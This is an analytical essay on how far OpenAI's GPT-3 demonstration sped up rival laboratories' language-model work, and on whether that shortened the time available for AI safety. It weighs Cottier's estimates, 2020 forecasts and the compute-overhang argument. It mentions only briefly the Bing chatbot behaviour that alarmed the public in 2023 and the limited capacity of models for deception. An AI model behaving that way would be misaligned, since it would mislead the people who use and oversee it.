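| Google | T5, Meena, the sparse GShard | LaMDA, May 2021 | Hao on shocked researchers and Dean's proposal to pool chips | Moderate for dense models and chips, weak for belief in scale | "Code red", then Gemini |
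| Meta | Dense models of up to 13 billion parameters | OPT-175B, trained by January 2022 | The OPT team's stated aim of replicating GPT-3 | Strong for design, weak for timing | Zuckerberg put the whole company behind the effort |
| Chinese laboratories | Small ERNIE models at Baidu | Yuan 1.0, October 2021 | Engineers at Huawei, Inspur and Baidu | Strong for engineers, thin for those who paid | Many new companies, much more funding |
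| Microsoft, as investor | $1 billion for OpenAI in 2019 | Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021, with Nvidia | Nadella's emails and testimony | Moderate | $10 billion, already in preparation |
| Start-up investors | – | – | Schmidt on Anthropic | Weak, because they were also backing the founders | Far larger rounds |

Except at Microsoft, the people who approved the budgets have said little, and the best accounts come from researchers or journalists. So there is better evidence about why engineers wanted these models than about why companies paid for them.

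No other GPT-3-like model became public until May 2021, a year after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier takes this as a sign that the later projects began after the paper came out, since a year is more than enough time for such a project; Meta's took 78 days. He also considers whether another laboratory had a similar result ready in May 2020 and held it back to avoid looking like an imitator. He thinks that laboratory would probably have improved its model and published within six months, which nobody did. But DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year, and another laboratory could have done the same, which weakens the argument.

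### How early GPT-3 came

Cottier estimated how much earlier GPT-3 appeared than an informed observer would have expected. A separate estimate covers the speed-up, meaning how many months earlier DeepMind and Google did their own work because they knew about GPT-3. The two are easy to confuse, but a result can arrive a year ahead of expectations without changing anyone's plans, or arrive on time and still prompt a company that had not been paying attention to act.

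He estimates the first quantity at 11 months, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. This figure is a weighted average of three estimates.

He began by extending the trend in training compute to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, using data from the research group Epoch on models published before GPT-3. The trend for language models alone reached that level 17 months after GPT-3 if he used the whole period since deep learning took off, and 9 months after it if he used only the recent large models. For models from all fields, the corresponding figures were 33 and 75 months. He weighted the four estimates by how much he trusted them, giving 0.4 to the 17-month estimate, 0.1 to the 75-month estimate and 0.2 to each of the others. Their weighted average is about 25 months, which matches his first estimate of June 2022.

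The 75-month line has a surprisingly large effect for something he trusted so little. Without it the average falls to 19 months.

Cottier acknowledged a more basic problem with this method. The trend describes a typical notable model, but GPT-3 was the most expensive of its time, and expensive models use more compute than the trend implies. Meena, for example, used about ten times as much as the trend for language models implied for January 2020. His second estimate therefore allows for a tenfold overshoot, using the date when the trend would reach 3 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of GPT-3's compute. That date is late July 2020, only 2 months after the GPT-3 paper.

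This second estimate takes the 17-month figure from the trend line and subtracts an allowance for a tenfold difference in compute. Compute for language models was growing by a factor of about 6.3 a year, so a tenfold increase took 15 months. With a fivefold allowance, the answer would be 6 or 7 months. Google's 2014 translation model had exceeded the trend by a factor of 18, and an allowance that large would make GPT-3 about two months late. Cottier chose the tenfold allowance by looking at the graph, without calculating how widely the models were scattered around the line.

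The third estimate, 12 months, comes from one researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. This person told Cottier that GPT-3 probably pushed other laboratories towards scaling "about a year earlier than they otherwise would have". Cottier knew that this remark was about the speed-up, not directly about when people had expected such a model, and he gave the estimate the least weight.

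With weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, the calculation is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

Other reasonable weights give quite different results.

| Weight on the trend | Weight on the trend with a tenfold allowance | Weight on the researcher's remark | Result in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 10.9 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 15.5 |
| One third | One third | One third | 13.0 |
| 37.5% | 62.5% | 0 | 10.6 |
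| 10% | 70% | 20% | 6.3 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 2.0 |

Leaving out the researcher hardly changes the estimate. It depends almost entirely on how much weight goes to comparing GPT-3 with the typical model and how much to comparing it with the most expensive ones. Each ten percentage points of weight moved from the most expensive models to the typical model adds 2.3 months. Cottier thought the comparison with the most expensive models came closer to what he wanted to know. A reader who was more confident of this than he was would conclude that GPT-3 was only a few months early.

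The interval of 5 to 17 months is also too narrow. Each of the three estimates had a margin of about ten months either way, and combining them as if their errors were independent gives a margin of about six months. But the first two estimates use the same data and trend. If the errors in those two were perfectly correlated, the margin would be about eight months and the interval would be 3 to 19 months. Cottier noted the correlation and wrote that his interval should probably be wider.

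### Six months for DeepMind and Google

Cottier's best guess for the speed-up at DeepMind and Google is six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He sensibly started from the 11 months. If a rival would have acted only after seeing a model like GPT-3, and somebody else would have shown it one 11 months later, OpenAI brought that rival's work forward by 11 months. The speed-up was smaller for a rival already working towards such a model.

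He then lowered the figure for two reasons. Interest in large pretrained models had been growing at the leading laboratories since 2018, and he thought the compute trends did not fully capture this. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with models such as BERT, also told him she didn't think GPT-3's size and abilities had surprised leading researchers. She called the model "impressive from an engineering point of view" and said somebody would inevitably have reached its scale. She said Google had the resources to do it before OpenAI, but she was unsure whether it would have made this a priority.

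Cottier lowered the estimate from 11 months to 6 by intuition, after hearing from Turc, Irving and the anonymous researcher. He had already used the researcher's "about a year" to reach the 11 months, so it counts twice. He widened the interval because he had "almost no knowledge" of what DeepMind and Google had been planning in 2020. He also could not rule out that inside knowledge, rather than the demonstration effect, caused some of the speed-up.

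Rethink Priorities also estimates that, if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have needed six months to discover either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws, with the same interval around the estimate. This fits poorly with its estimate that the GPT-3 paper sped up DeepMind's Gopher by six months. DeepMind finished training Gopher seven months after the paper, so without that help it would have finished after about 13 months, and it is hard to see who else would have reached GPT-3's abilities in six. Another group might have found the scaling laws sooner, and the intervals are wide enough for both estimates to be right, but the central figures are not very precise.

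The estimate does have one advantage over most testimony on this subject, because Cottier was describing the field as of mid-November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success could not have influenced his memories of 2020 or those of the people he interviewed.

Six months is a plausible figure for DeepMind, where Irving describes work already under way, followed by a push. For Google it is a rougher guess, because the effect differs by model. GPT-3 probably had no effect on the sparse models, but it could have brought PaLM forward by much more than six months. Cottier made no comparable estimate for the Chinese laboratories. They had been much further from GPT-3's scale, so it may have sped them up by more.

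### What people expected in 2020

Forecasts from 2020 help guard against hindsight, because the forecasters did not know what the rivals would do. Two people who took GPT-3 very seriously made opposite forecasts.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen argued that OpenAI's competitors had the money, hardware and people, and lacked only "the courage of their convictions". He considered Google Brain too practical and short-term for expensive speculation. He thought DeepMind wanted to rebuild the brain's abilities one module at a time, saw no need to hurry because Google paid its bills, and would never "bet the company" on a single bold project. On 26 October 2020, he noted that nobody else had announced a dense model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, let alone one near GPT-3's size.

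DeepMind began training Gopher the following month, though Gwern could not have known this. His prediction was literally correct, since Gopher was one project in a broad portfolio. But he had expected DeepMind's philosophy to keep it from building such a model for a long time, and DeepMind built one within months.

*Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020) made the opposite forecast, that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, on "timelines measured in months". Andy Jones posted it on the forum LessWrong on 27 July 2020, just after the excitement on Twitter had peaked. He used "overhang" to mean a period in which people could already build a far more powerful system but hadn't realised it.

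Most of his argument was about money. He put GPT-3's cost at $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent around $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment. A project a hundred times the size of GPT-3 might cost $1 billion, and Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market. In his view, executives only had to stop treating language models as "cutesy blue-sky research".

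Jones also considered other obstacles. He thought a model a thousand times larger than GPT-3 would need about 10 trillion tokens, but the world's 130 million books alone held more words than that. He worried more about chips. GPT-3 had used about 1% of the data-centre hardware that Nvidia sold in a quarter, so several companies each attempting a hundredfold increase could buy up the entire supply. Connecting 500,000 chips would also be much harder than connecting 500, and he acknowledged that solving such problems might take longer than a few months.

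The far larger projects that Jones feared did not follow. PaLM, the largest of the later models, used eight times GPT-3's compute and appeared 20 months after his post. Nine months after posting, Jones called the piece rather shrill and admitted that "reality has substantially undershot my fears". He still believed that companies could afford far larger projects, but convincing the people with the budgets had proved much harder than he expected. He had also assumed that his alarm at GPT-3 was typical, when it was extreme.

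A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* made a better prediction by looking only at Google's earlier behaviour. The commenter noted that Google had built T5, which was much larger than GPT-2, in only half a year and had concluded that size was a key to progress. It would therefore be no surprise if Google released a trillion-parameter model that year. Google's Switch Transformer passed a trillion parameters in January 2021, although it was a sparse model. Because the prediction did not depend on GPT-3, it supports the view that part of what followed GPT-3 was coming anyway.

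Gwern and Jones were outsiders from a small community unusually interested in scaling, and neither knew any rival's plans. Both believed that companies could afford much larger models but were reluctant to build them. Rethink Priorities later reached a similar conclusion about DeepMind and Google, finding that they had the engineers, data and chips but had not grasped how useful GPT-3-like models were or how predictably they improved. If that is right, a demonstration could prompt them to act. The actual response fell between the two forecasts. Rivals built models of roughly GPT-3's size within one or two years, but nobody spent $1 billion on one.

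### Researchers, executives and the size of the cheque

Jones had expected GPT-3 to change executives' minds. The main competing explanation is that GPT-3 persuaded researchers, but executives and investors did not act until ChatGPT. Karen Hao describes this pattern at Google, Meta and the Chinese companies, most clearly at Meta, where researchers asked for resources to pursue large language models after GPT-3 but the company's leaders were not interested. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, disliked OpenAI's reliance on scale and thought the method would soon reach its limits. Hao writes that after ChatGPT, Mark Zuckerberg deeply regretted sitting out the trend and put Meta's full resources into catching up.

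Hao was writing after ChatGPT, when it was natural to divide the story at its release. Gwern had noticed a similar division in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. When someone asked him under Jones's post whether he had changed his mind, he replied that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020, DeepMind rather quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. He now thought management was the bigger obstacle. The two laboratories seemed unable to turn their research into visible products, and their researchers kept leaving for start-ups where they could. He thought Meta was taking up scaling grudgingly, because it needed results worth publishing.

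The explanation is too simple in one respect. Gopher and PaLM were trained for weeks on 4,096 and 6,144 of Google's chips, respectively. Researchers cannot assign themselves that many, so someone with authority over budgets must have accepted the case for both models before ChatGPT was released. Microsoft's plans of April 2022 also predate ChatGPT.

The two periods differ more in the size of the decisions than in the rank of the people making them. Cottier found that every developer of a GPT-3-like model had needed roughly $1 million to $10 million for compute. A large technology company can spend that on research without expecting a product, and can stop afterwards without much embarrassment. GPT-3 was enough to win approval for projects of this size. Merging two laboratories, pooling their chips or committing tens of billions to data centres requires a company to give up other plans. Before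 doing that, most executives apparently wanted evidence that ordinary people would use a language model, and ChatGPT provided it. ChatGPT also threatened Google's existing business in a way executives would notice, which the GPT-3 paper had not done.

Chinchilla offers a technical explanation for some of the slow growth between 2020 and 2022. It can explain why nobody built a model with 17 trillion parameters, but it came out only in March 2022, and it strengthened the case for spending more on compute. The lack of projects a hundred times larger than GPT-3 still looks like a failure to persuade funders.

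ChatGPT therefore probably had the larger effect on how much companies spent, and GPT-3 the larger effect on what their researchers built before that. No estimate like Cottier's exists for ChatGPT, so any comparison in months would be guesswork. But the difference in spending is so large that it would remain even if the figures were considerably wrong.

### Whether ChatGPT was a separate cause

OpenAI made ChatGPT by further training a successor to GPT-3 on people's judgments of its answers. Without GPT-3, the company could not have released anything like ChatGPT in November 2022. If we ask what would have happened if OpenAI had never built GPT-3, we can therefore treat the two as stages of one development, and the reaction to ChatGPT as partly a delayed effect of the decision to train GPT-3.

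The answer changes if the question is about publication. ChatGPT depended on GPT-3's technology, which OpenAI would have had even without publishing the paper. If OpenAI had published nothing in May 2020 but released ChatGPT on the same day it actually did, executives would still have seen a popular product and probably reacted with much the same alarm. The spending that followed ChatGPT should therefore not be counted as an effect of the GPT-3 paper on rivals. The API is harder to separate, because it brought OpenAI customers and revenue, and Microsoft wanted to see revenue before investing $10 billion. If OpenAI had kept GPT-3 completely secret, it might have had too little money to reach ChatGPT on schedule.

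GPT-3 was also not enough to cause the reaction that followed ChatGPT. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 for more than two years without a comparable response. DeepMind had a conversational version of Gopher and Google had LaMDA, but neither company turned its model into a public chatbot before OpenAI did. OpenAI's decision to offer one to everyone for free was a separate step with effects of its own.

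GPT-3 and ChatGPT may also have strengthened each other's effects. When ChatGPT appeared, Google and DeepMind already had the teams that had trained PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google could combine those teams to build Gemini. How much of this readiness Google owed to GPT-3 depends on how far GPT-3 sped up this earlier work. If it saved six months, then without it DeepMind would have finished Gopher around June 2021 and Google would have announced PaLM around October 2022, both before ChatGPT's release. If it saved 18 months, the top of Cottier's interval, PaLM would have slipped to October 2023, and Google would have had to respond to ChatGPT without it.

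## Whether the demonstration was a central harm of OpenAI

Some people who worry about advanced AI think that showing other companies the value of scale was among the worst things OpenAI did. In their view, GPT-3 set its rivals to work sooner and left the world less time to learn how to make much more powerful systems safe. The full argument has four premises:

1. Rivals built large language models earlier because of GPT-3.
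2. Their earlier start left less time for safety work before AI becomes dangerous.
3. The loss of that time outweighed whatever the earlier start gained.
4. The net loss was large compared with OpenAI's other effects, which makes it a central harm.

The evidence that rivals moved earlier is fairly good, although the estimate of six months for DeepMind and Google is very uncertain. But this does not mean that dangerous systems will arrive sooner. OpenAI was ahead, so a rival's faster progress advanced the most capable models only if the rival overtook OpenAI, made OpenAI hurry, or published something other developers could use. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed the whole field how to train better models. Gopher could have had little effect on other developers during the year DeepMind kept it private.

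### Critics who fear advanced AI

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who helps run the research programme AI Safety Camp, published a long criticism of the OpenAI researchers who later founded Anthropic. He called them "moderate accelerationists" who had sped up AI and given flawed safety reasons for doing so. He objected that the scaling-law paper of January 2020 drew competitors' attention to scaling, though he did not think it contained a dangerous secret. He pointed out that there had been scientific interest in speeding up fission reactions too. He thought the GPT-3 paper began like a recipe, and asked why anyone who wanted to hold competitors back would "tell them the way".

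Ellen warned readers that his post was "not a balanced analysis". He wrote that Anthropic's staff already argued their own side well and that he wanted to supply the case against them. He put most weight on the decisions to scale GPT and to found a competitor, claiming that each "shortened timelines so much that no other actions taken could compensate". As an estimate of the effect, he guessed that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

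He also thinks nobody can keep a general AI safely under control. If he is right, extra months of technical research would not have solved the problem, and the lost time matters mainly because campaigners could have used it to persuade companies or governments to stop. Someone who expects the research to succeed would value those months as time to do it.

Connor Leahy, who had already criticised OpenAI for publishing GPT-3, led the AI safety company Conjecture, which made a more general criticism in early 2023. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* responds to safety researchers who excuse work that makes AI more capable by saying that somebody else would soon have done it. The paper argues that research is not an efficient market. Few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning before ChatGPT, and they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed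 obvious to one group could go unused elsewhere.

In the discussion under the post, Conjecture's writers applied this to OpenAI. They thought GPT-2 and GPT-3 had settled the direction of the field by making scaling famous. Without those models, researchers might have built AI from smaller, specialised parts, which Conjecture considered safer. If this is right, OpenAI's influence was far greater than a six-month speed-up, but the argument is hard to reconcile with Meena and GShard, which Google developed without seeing GPT-3.

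### Karen Hao's objection

Ellen took much of his history from Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, but Hao objects to something else. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), an interview about the book, she says she is criticising only Silicon Valley's "scale-at-all-costs approach". In her account, companies take people's data without their consent and use up their land, water and energy. Their products are meant to replace workers instead of helping them, and a few companies make all these decisions without asking the public. One of her examples is Elon Musk's data centre in Memphis, powered by about 35 unlicensed gas turbines that pollute a community already short of clean air.

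Hao has little sympathy for Ellen's fears about artificial general intelligence. Hao calls belief in it "quasi-religious", whether people expect utopia or extinction, because scientists do not agree on what human intelligence is. She says both groups conclude that they must control the technology themselves.

She prefers small models built for a single purpose. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, asked its community whether it wanted a speech-recognition tool and explained how it would use and protect the recordings. It then collected a couple of hundred hours of speech within days, which was enough for a good model. She also cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which said it had trained a model for about $6 million, as proof that American companies' enormous spending was unnecessary.

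The DeepSeek example is weaker evidence about 2020 than it looks. By Hao's own account, DeepSeek's engineers combined techniques that others had already published. Researchers had worked out many of those techniques on large models, so DeepSeek may have needed the expensive approach to come first. The Māori project shows that a small model can do one job well, but OpenAI claimed that GPT-3 could do many.

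Hao's objection doesn't depend on lost time for safety research, but it relies even more than Ellen's on the claim that scaling was not inevitable. If the industry would not have scaled up without OpenAI's example, OpenAI shares the blame for all the data centres and lost jobs that resulted. But if the industry would have done the same six months later, OpenAI only brought those harms forward by six months.

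### Would somebody else have done it?

According to Ellen, Amodei's team expected another company to scale up language models soon if OpenAI did not. Hao disagrees. She cites the refusals of Google's and Meta's leaders, and the Chinese researcher who told her that no team in his country could have raised the money. She concludes that scaling up the models required OpenAI's particular combination of billionaire founders, unusual ideology and Sam Altman's gift for raising money.

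This is good evidence that no other company was about to stake its future on language models. But a rival could build something like GPT-3 for millions of dollars without making that commitment. Meena, which Google trained before GPT-3 came out, suggests that someone would have built a dense model of GPT-3's size within a year or two.

Ellen adds that Google had refrained from training on copyrighted text. That is at least too strong, because Google trained T5 on a huge collection of web pages in 2019, and much of the text on the web is copyrighted.

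Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, still describes humanity as entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". By January 2026 many companies were building powerful AI, so he could be right about the present even if he was wrong in 2019. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the risks depend on the choices of the people who build AI, and that *how* they build it matters enormously in a world where many actors can. GPT-3 helped to bring some of those actors into the field, so a developer can't justify that demonstration by pointing to the number of competitors.

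The argument that someone else would eventually have made the same demonstration is a poor answer to the complaint that OpenAI made it happen sooner. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, defends much of what his team did there. But in the discussion of his 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he rejected the idea that work has no effect if others would have done it later. He wrote that in most of science and engineering, the main effect anyone has is to make things happen sooner.

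### The lead OpenAI gave away

Amodei had a safety argument for building GPT-3 quickly. OpenAI had warned that models like GPT-2 could be dangerous, and larger ones might be worse. Hao writes that Amodei nevertheless told the company to scale up as fast as possible, but not to release the result immediately. He argued, and Altman agreed, that a developer far ahead of its competitors could stop to make its model safe, but would be tempted to skip that work if they were close behind.

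The plan could work only while competitors did not know what OpenAI knew. If Ben Cottier's guess is right and OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, it was about fourteen months ahead of DeepMind, which finished training Gopher in December 2020. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper halfway through that period and began selling access a month later. Ellen writes that Amodei had not intended such a quick commercial release and apparently felt that Altman had misled him. Altman is harder to blame for the paper, because Amodei's own team wrote it.

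Amodei left OpenAI in the same month that DeepMind finished training Gopher. He had wanted to use OpenAI's lead over DeepMind for safety, but much of that lead was now gone. Some of his colleagues stayed and continued the work, so the time OpenAI had gained was not entirely wasted. But anyone who argues for racing ahead has to show how a lab would keep its lead, and OpenAI gave up most of its secrecy within a year.

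Anthropic later adopted a more cautious policy. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) it said that it generally did not publish work on capabilities because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said that it had trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and had used it for safety research before offering it to the public. The people who had led the work on GPT-3 evidently came to accept part of the case against publishing it. (Secrecy also suits a company with competitors, so safety need not have been the only reason.)

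### Language models for alignment research

Amodei also wanted a powerful language model for his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. This method trains one model to predict which results people will prefer, then trains another to produce results that the first scores highly. In 2017 one of his teams had used it to teach a simulated figure to do backflips, by asking people which of its attempts looked better. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted to move on to a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences".

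Christiano explains in his post why this mattered to alignment researchers. He already expected RLHF to fail in some situations, such as when an AI's work is too complicated for a person to judge. He hoped to develop better methods, such as having other AI systems help the human judge, but those methods are built from the same parts as RLHF, and many researchers in 2017 thought that even RLHF would take an impractical amount of human effort. He wanted to get RLHF working first and then study how it failed. When he tried it that year with an older kind of language model, the results were not promising enough to scale up.

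This is a good argument for building capable language models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had to enlarge them as fast as it could. Geoffrey Irving's team at OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, before the GPT-3 paper came out.

This argument is even weaker as a defence of the demonstration, because OpenAI's own alignment researchers could use GPT-3 whether or not anyone at Google had read about it. Researchers elsewhere did gain something from publication. DeepMind had begun to scale up language models partly for alignment work, so if GPT-3 brought Gopher forward by six months, a safety team got a much better model to study six months sooner. Critics who count those months as a loss to safety should subtract that benefit.

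Ellen thinks the benefit is small. In his view, RLHF made models only superficially safer, and any company with customers would have fixed the same faults. His example is Microsoft, which restrained its Bing chatbot in 2023 after its behaviour alarmed the public. Christiano agrees that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually, but he thinks adopting it early gave researchers practical experience with a real system, which they need for more ambitious methods.

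### The compute overhang

Another defence of early scaling is that delay can be dangerous. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful even when nobody trains large models on them. If developers spend little on training, they build up a compute overhang, a stock of affordable computing power not yet used to train large models. When someone does use it, models could jump from weak to very powerful too fast for anyone to study the stages in between. Scaling up early uses some of that stock, which makes a later jump smaller.

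Christiano says that this was a fairly common argument at OpenAI in its early years. He would rather the first systems able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a larger budget is harder to multiply suddenly. Altman made a similar case in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), writing that starting early and then progressing slowly was probably the safest combination. Christiano has guessed that the smaller overhang did more good than all the direct safety work that the AI safety community would have added if progress had been slower.

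Ellen has three objections. First, chip makers respond to demand, so training larger models leads factories to make more chips, and the overhang may not shrink. Second, anyone racing recklessly could use the same excuse. He adds that Altman, after arguing for using up the available chips, sought investment from the United Arab Emirates to make more of them. Third, the argument assumes that someone will build AGI, although governments have banned new technologies before.

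The argument about chip production is Ellen's strongest, but it applies much better to ChatGPT than to GPT-3. The models that followed GPT-3 generally cost between $1 million and $10 million in compute, far too little to make Nvidia build new capacity. The boom after ChatGPT did raise demand for chips enormously.

For the same reason, the models that GPT-3 inspired can hardly have reduced the overhang. According to Andy Jones, the largest technology companies could already have afforded a $1 billion project in 2020. A few runs costing 1% of that or less left nearly all of that money unused. GPT-3's example could have reduced the overhang only indirectly, by helping to start the boom earlier, when chips were less powerful, and ChatGPT would deserve most of the credit for that too.

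### Two ways a six-month speed-up could end

It is generous to the critics to assume that GPT-3's example brought the whole field, and not just DeepMind and Google, forward by six months. Even then, the effect on safety depends on whether that speed-up lasted.

If it was permanent, every later model arrives six months early, so a system that would have appeared in March 2027 appears in September 2026. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that models' task horizons double roughly every four months. A task horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete about half the time. Six months contain one and a half such doublings:

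2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

Without the speed-up, a model that can now manage seventeen-hour tasks would manage only six-hour ones. Cottier's interval for the speed-up is 1 to 18 months, which corresponds to a factor of 1.2 to 23. The factor of 2.8 therefore helps show how much difference half a year makes at today's pace, but it is too uncertain to treat as a measurement.

Conjecture drew a curve on which a slight increase in progress now brings a catastrophe significantly closer. One reader replied that the effect does not grow over time, because under exponential growth a one-year jump in progress makes every later milestone arrive one year earlier, however distant it is.

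The speed-up could also fade. If every serious developer is later using all the chips it can buy, or all the money investors will give it, a company that started six months early has no more chips than it would have had anyway. The next generation of models then arrives when it would have without GPT-3, and the early start has only given people six extra months with the previous generation.

Christiano expects a mixture of the two. In a comment under Conjecture's post, he suggested that making AI look one year more advanced today might bring later systems forward by half a year. Producing chips, training new researchers and building products all take time, and excitement about AI can speed them up only so much. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, replied that he would guess the same but had seen some evidence against it. In his group's data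 on AI and other technologies, a large advance did not seem to slow the progress that followed. He stressed that the work was preliminary and unpublished, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics.

A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *s* be the original speed-up in months and *p* the share of it that lasts until dangerous systems arrive. The period before rivals have large language models becomes *s* months shorter. The period between those models and dangerous ones becomes (1 − *p*) × *s* months longer. If a month in the later period is worth *w* times as much to safety as a month in the earlier one, the net gain, counted in earlier months, is

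s × (w × (1 − p) − 1)

The table gives the result for a speed-up of six months.

| Share of the speed-up that lasts | Dangerous systems arrive earlier by | Net gain if later months are worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6 months | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| 90% | 5.4 months | −5.4 | −4.8 | 0 |
| Half | 3 months | −3 | 0 | +24 |
| None | 0 | 0 | +6 | +54 |

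Christiano illustrated how the two effects could cancel out with a case in which half of the speed-up lasts and later safety work is worth twice as much. He also wrote that most of the safety community's work at the time was at most a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe would be. At that ratio, the speed-up would do no net harm even if almost all of it lasted.

The table overstates the benefit of early scaling in one respect, because the value of the extra months depends on when they come. If a speed-up from 2021 had faded by the end of 2022, the extra months would have come in between, when the available models were not much more informative than GPT-3. Those months would not be ten times as valuable as earlier ones, and possibly not even twice as valuable. The large gains in the right-hand column require the speed-up to fade late, shortly before dangerous systems arrive.

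The speed-up probably faded fairly early, at least in part. ChatGPT made Google, Meta and the Chinese companies revise their plans at the end of 2022, and they would have done so whether or not they had started six months earlier. Their spending then rose, and the earlier start had little effect on how much. But their teams kept the experience they had gained, so some of the speed-up may have survived.

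The calculation also leaves out competition. If GPT-3 gave OpenAI more rivals, each of them may have felt more pressure to hurry, and may have used the extra months less effectively for safety than an unhurried developer could have.

Despite these differences, Christiano and Conjecture agree that faster progress switched at some point from doing good to doing harm. Christiano thinks the world would probably be better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, because people would have had longer to respond to the risk, but he puts the switch at around the time of GPT-3. Conjecture's writers put it at about GPT-2. If either date is right, a demonstration that made rivals hurry after May 2020 probably did some harm on balance.

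### How valuable six months would be

Dario Amodei now argues for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers used it for alignment. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and alignment. Six months is between a quarter and a half of the time Amodei wants, and about four times Anthropic's six-week minimum.

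Losing six months seems less serious than these comparisons suggest, because Amodei specifically wants more time with today's models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. A permanent speed-up that began in 2021 would not have shortened that period, because today's models and the dangerous ones would both have arrived six months early. The lost months would have come from the years when researchers had only weaker models to study.

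Amodei thinks such years were worth little. He writes that the 2023 proposals to pause AI "made little sense" because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception. He compares trying to solve their alignment problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The comparison applies even more strongly to the years before GPT-3. This view is convenient for him, since he led the work on GPT-3 and by 2023 was raising money to train far larger models at Anthropic. But Christiano had given a similar reason earlier, writing that little work to reduce AI risk was going on in a typical week of 2018.

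Some kinds of preparation don't depend on having advanced models. Legislators need time to pass laws, governments to negotiate with each other, and universities to train safety researchers. A permanent six-month speed-up leaves six months less for all of this. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) argued that a very low level of risk would require many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than that. Six months would be a small part of the time he thinks the world needs. But he would have less reason than Amodei to dismiss months lost in 2020, since diplomats could have used them without a better model to study.

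### What else OpenAI did

The demonstration was a *central* harm only if it was large compared with the other ways in which OpenAI sped up AI or made it more dangerous. The strongest other candidate is the founding of OpenAI itself. Ellen describes a pattern in which people who distrust one AI company start another. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind under Google, and the Amodeis founded Anthropic because they distrusted Altman. Each time, the industry gained another developer of powerful AI.

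Ellen's estimate suggests that publishing GPT-3 was not the main problem. If OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by three years, the six months that DeepMind and Google may have gained from seeing GPT-3 look modest, though the two figures measure different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other. In Ellen's view, OpenAI did most of the damage by building the technology, and would have done much of it even if it had kept its results secret for longer.

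The staff who left are another candidate. OpenAI gave Amodei and his colleagues the experience and reputation they needed to found Anthropic. The scaling laws also affected when they left. One of them told Hao that the cost of training a leading model would keep "going up and up and up", so a group that wanted to start its own company was "on a clock". OpenAI's discovery produced a new rival whose founders did not need to learn of it from a paper.

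Anthropic's effect on safety is disputed. It describes its strategy as a "race to the top", competing on safety so that other companies copy its practices. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and that its example leads others to join both races. He thinks it could promote good practices just as well from second place. Whether Anthropic has done more harm or good, it has been among the leading developers for years and still influences the others, so it has probably mattered more than a paper that brought some projects forward by a few months in 2021.

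ChatGPT's release probably had a larger effect too, but estimates vary. In the discussion of Christiano's post in early 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT had added the equivalent of $10 billion to investment in AI, an increase of 2% to 5% on his estimated total of $200 billion to $500 billion. He thought each extra dollar would speed up dangerous AI perhaps three to five times as much as an average dollar, because companies would aim more of the new money directly at AGI. Christiano, who said he had not thought about it much, estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

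Cottier's six months and Christiano's one to four weeks measure different things, so the larger number doesn't show that GPT-3 mattered more. Cottier estimated the effect on work at two rivals, while Christiano estimated the effect on when powerful AI would arrive anywhere. Christiano also assumed that people would soon have noticed how good language models had become, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. Because GPT-4 is also an OpenAI product, his estimate is of little use for judging what would have happened without OpenAI. Both men were writing before companies had committed hundreds of billions of dollars a year to data centres.

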